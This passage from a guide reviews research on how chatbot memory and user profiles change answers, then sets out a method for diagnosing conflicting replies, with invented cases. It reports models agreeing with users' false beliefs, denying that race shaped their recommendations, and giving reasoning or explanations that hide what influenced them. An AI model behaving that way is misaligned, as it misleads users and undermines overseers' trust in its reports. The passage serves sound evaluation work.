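Even this comparison probably exaggerates the harm. The prompt for retrieved chats instructed the model to answer "based on the relevant chat history", although the researchers had chosen factual questions that the history couldn't answer. A model that followed this instruction would have to reply that the chats don't mention the subject. The automatic judge accepted only replies containing the right answer, so it would have marked that reply as wrong. The formula likewise counts any reply other than the right answer as a hallucination, even an abstention.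 A low factual score can therefore come from false statements, abstentions or both.

A second experiment tested whether these errors could spread to someone learning from the model. It used small models as pupils and larger ones as teachers, with no human participants. Each pupil asked about facts it had got wrong on its own until it reported that it understood. On average, accuracy was 10.5% lower for pupils whose teacher had a user's history than for pupils whose teacher had none. But teachers without a history were also asked to explain in detail, as if to a beginner, while teachers with one were asked to answer concisely from the chats. Pupils may learn less from short answers. The correction raised the affected pupils' accuracy by 7.0% on average, but it may also have cancelled some of the effect of the instruction, so this gain doesn't show how much of the drop came from the history.

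### Separating the history from chance

The definition compares one answer with another, which works only if each answer would stay the same when the question is repeated. Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time, with or without the user's history. A tester who collects one answer in each condition will get a right answer without the history and a wrong answer with it in $0.6\times0.4=24\%$ of tests. All of these would look like personalisation-induced hallucinations, though the history had no effect. The reverse would be just as common, but the definition doesn't cover it.

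Sun and colleagues avoided most of this randomness by always selecting the model's most probable next token. But this can exaggerate or hide the effect of the history, the same drawback Miller describes for temperature 0.

Repeating the question in both conditions and subtracting the error rates solves both problems:

$$E(x,u)=P(\text{wrong}\mid x,u)-P(\text{wrong}\mid x)$$

In the example, $E$ is $40\%-40\%=0$. A positive $E$ means the history causes errors, and a negative $E$ means it prevents them. "Wrong" here should mean a false answer, with abstentions counted separately.

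Sun and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen models from 2024. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in March 2026. They used a language model to write conversations in which a user insists on a misconception and an assistant politely corrects it. In one, the user claims that adenine pairs with uracil in DNA, but it pairs with thymine. The researchers fed each conversation into Mem0, MemOS and Zep, three commercial systems that give a model memory, and then asked a multiple-choice question on the same subject. The table shows how many of GPT-5.2's initially correct answers became wrong.

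| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| The whole earlier conversation | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 5.1% | 41.3% |
| Memories from MemOS | 4.3% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 5.2% | 18.4% |

The first row presumably shows chance variation between runs, since nothing else had changed. Memory therefore added only about two to three percentage points on science and medicine. Some other models did worse. Qwen 3.5 with Mem0, for example, switched to the user's mistaken option on 14.4% of the science questions it had answered correctly, compared with 3.5% when given the whole conversation.

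The figures for moral questions are much larger, but they aren't rates of factual error. The questions come from a set of everyday dilemmas that crowd workers largely agreed on, and the stored memory describes a norm the user holds. Some users might want a chatbot to take their values into account, though few would want it to drop a widely shared judgement without saying so.

### Agreement with users' false beliefs

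Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Bensal and colleagues trace much of it to the way memory systems summarise conversations. Giving the model the whole conversation did little harm on science questions because it included the assistant's corrections. The memory systems tended to keep what the user had said and drop the reply. When the researchers replaced Mem0's memories with a summary of both sides, the share of right science answers that switched to the user's mistaken option fell from 4.3% to 1.3%. On moral questions, it fell from 41.0% to 12.8%.

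A user's true beliefs are just as influential. In another version of the test, the user was right. With the memories, the model correctly answered about 40% of the science questions it would otherwise have got wrong. A test that counts only harmful switches or includes only mistaken users would miss this benefit.

Xiang and colleagues also planted misleading memories, some of them familiar falsehoods and others harmless preferences that pointed to a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3% of their objective questions correctly with no memory, and between 56.3% and 63.4% with seven different memory systems. Even without memory, 18.7% of its answers matched the wrong ones that the misleading memories pointed to, compared with 32.0% to 42.7% with the memory systems. A tester who attributed every matching error to memory would therefore overstate its effect.

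Simple instructions didn't fix the problem. When Xiang and colleagues told the model to use memory only when appropriate, it got better at following evidence that conflicted with the user's past statements, but 13% to 21% worse at questions that called for personalisation. Asking "Are you sure?" usually made the results worse.

Even a true memory can mislead a chatbot. *Memadapter* (2026) used only memories that were accurate and relevant to the question, and answer accuracy fell from 96.0% to 77.3%. Of the answers that were right without memory, 19.4% became wrong, and all of these moved towards the memory. Chance is a poor explanation, because random errors would have gone in other directions too.

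The comparison of real and simulated users left open whether adding any text at all would lower accuracy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) included a control with unrelated text in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They wrote 3,298 messages tailored to particular invented users and designed to invite agreement, then sent them to 14 models with different contexts. A profile of the matching user, placed directly before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A long, impersonal analytical text lowered inappropriate agreement slightly. Conversations with a different invented user also raised it, which suggests that a personal tone has some effect even when the details don't fit.

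Bhattacharjee and colleagues classified each claim before judging the reply, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. Their measure includes moral judgements and users' opinions of themselves as well as facts, so false facts can't account for all seven points.

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same questions with no user context, with a profile, with retrieved memories, and with both. The memories were related to the question but contained nothing that would help answer it. Accuracy on standard knowledge and reasoning questions fell most with the profile. Comparing only personalised and non-personalised answers wouldn't have shown which part to change.

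None of these studies shows how often memory causes false answers in everyday use, because they used memories chosen or written to bear on the question. *PersistBench* is an extreme case, with a median failure rate for sycophancy of 97% across 18 models, but the researchers had used a search program to find combinations of memory and question that made models fail. If one real question in 100 touched on a false belief in the user's memory, and the memory raised the error rate on those questions by 20 percentage points, the overall error rate would rise by only 0.2 points. These studies did not measure how often real questions touch on such beliefs, and only data from real accounts can show that.

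### Users who seem less educated or less fluent

A profile can affect accuracy even if it contains no opinion about the subject. Sadi and colleagues cite research by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), who found that models performed worse for users who seemed less educated or less proficient in English. Such a gap is unjustified when the question has a fixed answer. Some users may be better served by a simpler explanation, but the fact in it should be the same.

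If a tester adds spelling mistakes to a question to show that the user isn't fluent, the wording changes as well as the user. The tester can avoid this problem by putting the information in a profile and leaving the question unchanged, as long as the profiles differ only in education or only in fluency. Refusals again need to be counted separately, because a chatbot that declines more often for one group gives that group worse service without telling it anything false.

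Sadi and colleagues' tests of user identity show why the comparison group matters. They asked 50 harmless medical questions of the same five open-weight models they used in their test of missing referents. They asked each question either with no introduction or after a sentence presenting the asker as a patient, a physician or a pharmacology researcher.

| Stated identity | Average length of medical answers | Safety answers with a warning |
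|---|---|---|
| None | 188 words | 90.8% |
| Patient | 259 words | 99.2% |
| Physician | 268 words | 94.4% |
| Researcher | 268 words | 89.6% |

After adjusting for differences between models and questions, answers were about 45% longer when users stated any identity than when they stated none. Answers to patients and physicians were about equally long. If the researchers had compared only physicians with anonymous users, they might have concluded that models write more for experts. The right control for "I am a physician" is therefore another statement about the asker.

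Longer answers are more likely to contain at least one error, so stating an identity could, by lengthening answers, raise the share marked wrong without making any single claim less reliable. Sadi and colleagues measured length, not accuracy or usefulness, so the extra text may be helpful or just padding.

The last column of the table comes from a separate set of 50 safety questions, such as why people should never mix bleach and ammonia. The research team expected models to warn experts less often, but found no clear drop for physicians or researchers. The high figure for patients is hard to interpret because the asker in that sentence had just received a prescription, which may itself call for a warning.

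In a further test, the models filled in pronouns for people mentioned in a sentence. For a nurse, they chose "she" 117 times and "he" once. For an engineer, they chose "he" 73 times and "she" once. Most of the time, they wrote "they" or used no pronoun. These choices reveal a stereotype, but they aren't false statements about any real person, and they don't show how the models would treat a user who is a nurse.

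### True answers with a different emphasis

Memory can change the impression an answer gives even if all its claims are true. CITP tested this with 160 ChatGPT users in the last days before the US midterm elections, from 31 October to 3 November 2026. The participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. They installed a browser extension that used their own accounts to ask ChatGPT political questions, such as where the candidates stood on corporate corruption or how tariffs had affected the country. The extension asked each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off.

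Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). Neither judge was told which answers had used memory. The average difference between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 standard deviations (roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) greater than the difference between two answers without memory. With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's side.

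This study asked twice in each setting, so it has a noise baseline that many others lack. But the 0.12 figure compares the difference between settings with the memory-off baseline alone. If memory made answers more variable without changing their average slant, it would still raise this figure. Subtracting the average of the two baselines, as in the formula for $\Delta$, would remove this effect. The 0.10 shift is better evidence that memory tilts the answers, since extra variation wouldn't push Democrats' and Republicans' answers in opposite directions.

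The shift is small. If the ratings follow a roughly normal distribution, an answer with memory would lean further towards the user's side than one without memory about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if memory had no effect. The judges found an outright recommendation on how to vote in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. A small tilt could still matter across many conversations, but the audit didn't measure whether it changed anyone's opinion.

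The results are preliminary, and CITP says the numbers may change. Its description of how the answers differed has already changed slightly. Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* for the journalism site Nieman Lab, quoted a 9 November version in which answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. The 18 November version reports no substantial differences in sources or tone, and attributes the slant to what the answers emphasised. The answers without memory may also have reflected the user's name and location, in which case the audit would understate the effect of personalisation.

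The judges rated slant without checking whether the claims were true, so the audit can't show that memory made ChatGPT less accurate about the election. It also can't show that every shift was unwarranted, since a farmer and a car worker may reasonably want to hear about different effects of a tariff. To grade emphasis, a tester can list beforehand the points that any fair answer should contain, such as prices, jobs, government revenue and retaliation by other countries, and then check which ones each answer includes. A chatbot that always leaves out the points unwelcome to the user has a fault that checking its claims one by one would miss.

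### What users want from personalisation

Whether an adjustment is warranted depends partly on whether the user wants it. For *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues surveyed 1,200 people in the United States in April and May 2025. Each person saw 20 of 60 questions and said whether they would want a chatbot to personalise the answer automatically. They wanted this for 33.8% of objective questions and 47.7% of subjective ones. Personalisation was most popular for a question about what to make for dinner, at 66%, and least popular for two questions about Python code, at 21%.

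The figure of a third for questions with objective answers doesn't mean that people wanted different facts, because the survey let them base personalisation on characteristics such as their occupation or communication preferences. A beginner and a professional programmer can both want the same bug explained at their own level. An answer key can allow for this by fixing the facts and leaving the length, vocabulary and examples open.

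People also disagreed about where personalisation belongs. When the researchers asked participants for instructions to give a chatbot, 22% said it shouldn't personalise answers about work, while 9% wanted personalisation only for work. Any default setting will therefore be wrong for many users.

The researchers compared these wishes with the answers that 800 other people received in their own ChatGPT and Gemini accounts. They concluded that chatbots generally personalise more than people want. But they measured personalisation as the share of recommendations outside the five most common ones. A chatbot that picked five films at random from a list of 20 for each user would score about 75% without knowing anything about the users. Some of the apparent excess must be due to chance, but the study couldn't measure how much because it didn't repeat its queries.

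The results for food point the other way and are harder to explain by chance. Participants often wanted personalised suggestions for cuisines, but ChatGPT recommended both Italian and Mexican to 378 of the 387 who got a usable answer. It recommended Ethiopian to four people, Chinese to three and Vietnamese to one. The answers were very consistent and contained no false statements, but for users who had told the chatbot what they like to eat, the lack of variation would be the fault.

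## Diagnosing two conflicting answers and reporting the result

People discover most disagreements between chatbot answers by accident, when two of them compare screens. At that point they have only one reply each as evidence. They can still find the cause with the methods described so far if both kept a record of what they sent and can send it again.

### The procedure

1. Save both exchanges and their settings: the exact questions, the full replies, any earlier messages, the model and mode, the date, the cited pages, the custom instructions, the stored memory and the location each person shared.
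2. Check each answer against what is true for the person who received it, using a source the chatbot didn't choose.
3. Repeat each request in its own context, starting a new chat every time.
4. Swap the contexts by sending each person's question, word for word, from the other person's account. The four combinations of question and account show which of the two the answer follows.
5. Remove memory and location from the context, first separately and then together.
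6. Keep the search setting and model version fixed during steps 3 to 5, and judge the effect of a context only from replies to the same wording. Then change the search setting and the model one at a time.

Two answers can look different without conflicting. When Wang and colleagues tested for hidden drawbacks of personalisation, Claude Haiku 4.5 included the words "Given your background as a retired police officer" in its answer to a basic question about GDP. A grader should ignore such additions and compare the answers' claims.

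The grader also shouldn't be told which account an answer came from, especially if the grader is a language model. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models choose the better of two answers with invented labels. Swapping the labels "old (1950)" and "new (2025)" shifted GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first answer by 30 percentage points on factual questions, but its written explanations never mentioned the dates.

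The tester can also give the chatbot another person's profile, a control that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used. If that profile has the same effect as the user's own, the cause is probably the presence of a profile and not its contents.

### Matching results to a verdict

| What the checks show | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Both answers appear in both contexts at similar rates, and at least one is false | Chance guessing |
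| One person gets the same false answer nearly every time, even without memory and location | Self-consistent error |
| Each answer is right for its asker, and the answers trade places when the contexts do | Warranted variation |
| A false answer follows one context and disappears when the tester removes part of it | Context-induced error |
| The answers follow the wording, whichever account sends it | Wording effect |
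| With wording and context fixed, the answers follow the retrieved pages, the model or the date | Changed sources or model |
| Experts disagree even when they have every relevant detail | No agreed answer |

A self-consistent error can explain a disagreement when the model is wrong by default and something in the other person's request corrected it, such as a retrieved page or a remark in an earlier message. Repeating the question alone can't expose this kind of error.

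Several verdicts can apply to the same conflict. *Inter-Model Variability of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in Treatment Recommendations* examined advice about unruptured brain aneurysms. Each chatbot gave almost perfectly consistent recommendations, but ChatGPT and Gemini leaned towards treatment and Claude towards observation. Two patients with the same scan could get opposite advice because they used different models. The difference between models explains the conflict but doesn't show that either answer is wrong, since doctors can also disagree about such cases.

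In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose questions of this kind, such as whether to transfuse a patient with borderline haemoglobin. They put each question to six models in five separate sessions, which lets readers compare variation within and between models even though there is no answer key.

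### How many repeats are enough

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would split the answers between two contexts at least as unevenly as the tester observed. Suppose three replies from one account say "yes" and three from another say "no". There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six replies say "yes", and only two of them put all three in the same account. The probability is therefore $2/20=0.10$. For a perfect split with $n$ replies per account, it is

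$$p=\frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}$$

| Replies per context | $p$ for a perfect split | $p$ if one reply switches sides |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.048 |

Four replies per context are enough to reach significance at the usual 5% level if the split is perfect, and five are enough even with one stray answer. With one reply per context, the formula gives $p=1$, so the two original answers are not evidence that the contexts matter. The tester should leave them out of the count because their disagreement is the reason for running the test.

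Detecting weaker effects takes many more repeats. In the earlier example, with "000" in 16 of 20 replies for Sydney and 11 of 20 without a location, $p$ is 0.18. If those were the true rates, a tester would need about 60 replies in each context for an 80% chance of a significant result. For open questions, such as requests for recommendations, the tester also needs enough replies to see the usual range of content. Wang and colleagues found that this range stabilised after 20 to 30 samples.

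### An invented case with a mixed verdict

Ana and Ben both live in Manchester. They ask a chatbot when Mother's Day falls in 2027, and Ana gets 9 May while Ben gets 7 March. Britain celebrates on 7 March and the United States on 9 May, so Ben's answer is right for both of them. We can therefore rule out warranted variation without repeating the question.

They then send each wording ten times from each account. These are the numbers of replies that give the American date:

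| | Ana's account | Ben's account |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's wording | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ben's wording | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The error follows Ana's account. With her wording, the difference between the accounts has a $p$ of 0.005, while the difference between eight and seven is no evidence of a wording effect. Ana next removes parts of her context and sends her own wording ten more times in each condition:

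| Ana's context | American date |
|---|---|
| Memory and location | 8 of 10 |
| Location only | 1 of 10 |
| Memory only | 10 of 10 |
| Neither | 6 of 10 |

The chatbot's memory contains an old note that she lives in Boston. When she deletes only that note, the American date appears in one of ten replies, so the main diagnosis is a context-induced error. The remaining error suggests that about seven of the original eight errors came from the note and one from chance.

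The last row of the table shows why Ana had to remove memory and location separately. When both are missing, the model often assumes that the user is American, an assumption her location normally corrects. If she had removed both at once, the errors would have fallen only from eight to six ($p=0.63$), and she might have concluded that her context didn't contribute to them.

### Telling a context effect from a wording effect

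Adding a fact about the user also changes the wording of the prompt, and any change in wording can alter the answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Compared to What?* by testing DeepSeek-R1 on 919 clinical exam questions. Changing the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, but rewording one sentence changed 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without the rewording test, someone might have attributed the full 14.9% to gender.

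Yang and colleagues propose a second baseline. The tester rewords the original request without changing its meaning, altering about as much of the text as the edit being tested, and checks whether the edit has a larger effect than the rewording. When they reanalysed an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style on medical advice, only five of 120 tests remained significant, about as many as chance would produce.

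Similar rates of change don't prove that gender has no effect. Changing the gender could shift answers in one direction while rewording shifts them in all directions, and a count of changed answers would miss the difference. When the researchers tested for direction in a task of guessing people's occupations from their biographies, they did find a clear gender bias. A tester should therefore record which answer each change favours.

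How a user phrases a fact about themselves can also affect the answer. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) criticise studies that signal identity with a single cue, such as a name or an explicit statement, because models are sensitive to variations in the prompt. In the Mother's Day case, Ana could word the note about Boston in two or three ways before concluding that its content caused the difference.

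### Opposite answers about an API setting

A published account from March 2026 describes two colleagues who got conflicting answers from ChatGPT while working on a project that used OpenAI's API. One suggested making the model reason more to improve its accuracy. The other asked ChatGPT whether a change to the API call could do this, and ChatGPT answered that it wasn't possible. The first colleague then asked "essentially the same question" from a different account, and ChatGPT answered that it was possible, but that they would need to use OpenAI's Responses API.

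The right answer depends on the model, which the account leaves out. OpenAI's reasoning models had a setting for reasoning effort, but older models such as GPT-4o did not. So the "no" was false if the project used a reasoning model, but could have been right if the colleague had asked about an older one. The "yes" may also have contained an error, because OpenAI's older Chat Completions API also accepted the setting for many models.

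The writer suggests the wording, the custom instructions and the conversation history as possible causes, without claiming to know which was responsible. A few checks would have narrowed them down:

- The two complete conversations would show whether either person had named a model. If the colleague's chat was about GPT-4o, the difference could be warranted variation.
- Ten repeats from each account would show whether both answers appeared in both. If they did, chance would be the likely explanation.
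- Sending both wordings from both accounts would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the account. Repeating them without custom instructions, memory or earlier messages would then test the user context.
- Running the question with and without web search would show whether one reply depended on a retrieved page. A model that doesn't search may not know about a recent API feature.
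- Using the same model and mode in both accounts would test whether one person had simply been using a different version of ChatGPT.

The account includes none of this information, so it can't show that the two users' contexts had any effect. Suppose ChatGPT answered "no" 20% of the time for each user. If each asked once, they would get opposite answers in $2\times0.2\times0.8=32\%$ of cases. People are also more likely to write about a contradiction than about two matching answers, so one published example can't show how often contradictions happen.

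### Why the chatbot's own explanation is weak evidence

The colleagues could also have asked ChatGPT why it had said no, but its reply would have been another generated answer, based on the conversation in that account. The model couldn't have compared the two accounts because it had access to only one. *From Plausible to Actionable (2026)* argues that models lack access to the internal processes that produce their answers, and notes that their explanations can change between identical runs.

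*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) compared such explanations with measured effects. The researchers asked seven chatbots to recommend universities or neighbourhoods to invented American users, who stated their race, only hinted at it or gave no sign of it. They then asked each chatbot whether race had influenced its recommendations. When users had only hinted at their race, the chatbots acknowledged an influence at most 7.7% of the time.

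Chatbots' denials that race had influenced their answers were often unreliable. Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended neighbourhoods where an average of 11.3% of residents were Black when it had no information about the user's race. For Black users, the average was 17.8% when it later denied that race had played a part and 46.8% when it admitted it. The higher figure is weak evidence that the model could identify what had influenced its answer, because most admissions came after users had explicitly stated their race, which the chatbot could read in the conversation. Some denials may have been accurate. GPT-4o mini's university recommendations for Black users had almost the same average share of Black students after a denial (11.18%) as with no racial information (11.17%).

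Those models date from 2024, but newer ones also respond to a user's identity without mentioning it. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 the names, email addresses and occupations of 280 real and invented people. On average, Sonnet 5 reported 1.4 percentage points less confidence in predictions of its own behaviour when the user was a well-known AI researcher. For Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic, the drop was 5 points. The models' reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 118 of 14,066 trials, or 0.84%.

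A tester who searched the reasoning for mentions of the user would have missed nearly all of the evidence. But the full reasoning didn't necessarily omit an effect in the other 99%. The average shifts are so small that identity probably made no difference in many trials, and the researchers could read only summaries.

How often a model's reasoning mentions tailoring an answer depends partly on how the model learned the user's preference. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, gave 15 open-weight models clues about a user's preferences, such as political views. For answers that followed the preference, they checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. Every model recorded this decision less often when the clue came through a tool than when the same text was in the user's message, with gaps from 8 percentage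 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also recorded it less often when it had to infer the preference from material such as emails. The effect of tools is a particular problem for diagnosing personalisation, because some products retrieve memories through them.

Comparing the reasoning behind two conflicting answers may not help either. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind? (2026)* found that, for every model except GPT-4o, the step-by-step reasoning usually stayed very similar even when the model reached opposite conclusions on the same question. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted text into three models' reasoning that gave a reason for leaving a famous name off a list. When asked afterwards why the name was missing, the models mostly gave an unrelated explanation, although one usually gave the real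 reason when it sounded respectable.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness (2026)* found that a model's explanations help people or programs predict how it will answer related questions. But in one of its examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 based a prediction of someone's income on their occupation, then reversed it when only their race and marital status changed. *Strangers to Themselves (2026)* found that other models' answers predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own description of itself, which is a reason for caution about any apparent self-knowledge.

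A tester can treat the chatbot's explanation as a suggestion for what to check next. If the chatbot attributes its answer to a note in its memory, the tester can delete the note and repeat the question. It is best to finish the repeats before asking for an explanation, since that conversation could be saved in the account's memory.

### Reporting the result

A report needs to show how often the answers were wrong, how much they varied by chance and how much of the difference between contexts was justified. To estimate the justified part, pair every answer from one context with every answer from the other:

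$$W=\frac{\text{differing pairs in which both answers are right for their askers}}{\text{all differing pairs}}$$

$W$ is the warranted share. It is only an approximate share of the context effect, because some of the differing pairs differ by chance.

This example table combines the invented tax-year and Mother's Day results with two more invented cases. Each context has 20 replies, except in the Mother's Day case, where each has ten. The first figure in each pair is for the context named first.

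| Question and contexts | Wrong, of all replies | Abstained | Noise baseline | Context effect | Warranted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the tax year: UK, US | 20%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 17% | 63 points | 100% |
| Mother's Day: Ana, Ben | 80%, 10% | 0%, 0% | 28% | 46 points | 0% |
| Emergency number: Sydney, no location | 5%, 30% | 0%, 70% | 27% | 71 points | 68% |
| Composer of "Here Comes the Bride": two profiles | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0% | 0 points | None to assess |

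In the emergency-number case, the chatbot gives the user in Sydney "000" 19 times and "911" once. Without a location, it asks for the country 14 times and gives "911" with no explanation six times. Asking is the right reply when the location is unknown, so the difference between "000" and a question about the country is justified, but the unexplained "911" is an error. In the last case, the chatbot names Mendelssohn every time, but the composer was Wagner.

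Each row guards against a different misleading summary:

- "The chatbot contradicts itself about tax, so it must be hallucinating." The whole difference between the two countries is warranted, and the real errors are the 20% of wrong answers in the UK.
- "The chatbot gets Mother's Day wrong 45% of the time." This average hides an error rate of 80% for Ana and 10% for Ben. "Changing the account changed the answer in 74% of comparisons" is also misleading, because 28 points of that are noise.
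- "Without a location, the chatbot is right 70% of the time." It asked a question in those 70% of replies, and every number it actually gave was wrong.
- "The chatbot gives everyone the same answer, so it is reliable." It gave everyone the same wrong composer.

A report should give a separate abstention figure for each context, because abstentions can depend on how someone asks and a single rate would hide the difference. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested three chatbots on 67 aneurysm cases, each presented in four ways. None of the chatbots hedged when the case described the patient in the third person. When the patient spoke in the first person and expressed anxiety about treatment, Claude declined to commit in 13 cases.

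Reporting effects in percentage points also helps. *Plausible but Not Valid (2026)* changed one detail at a time in the profiles of simulated survey respondents and measured the effect in two ways. One common measure divides the average change by how much the changes vary between respondents, so a tiny shift can look large if it is nearly the same for everyone.

The report should state the wording, the contexts, the model version, the dates, the search setting, the number of repeats and the grading rules. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass (2026)* describes four audits of models that choose from a list of options. One audit found that swapping pronouns changed between 1% and 18% of decisions about pairs of occupations, while another found no demographic effect in 150 scenarios. A third found that removing the option to abstain turned abstentions into confident stereotyped choices. Their results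 differed partly because the audits used different methods, which readers could discover only if each audit described its methods.
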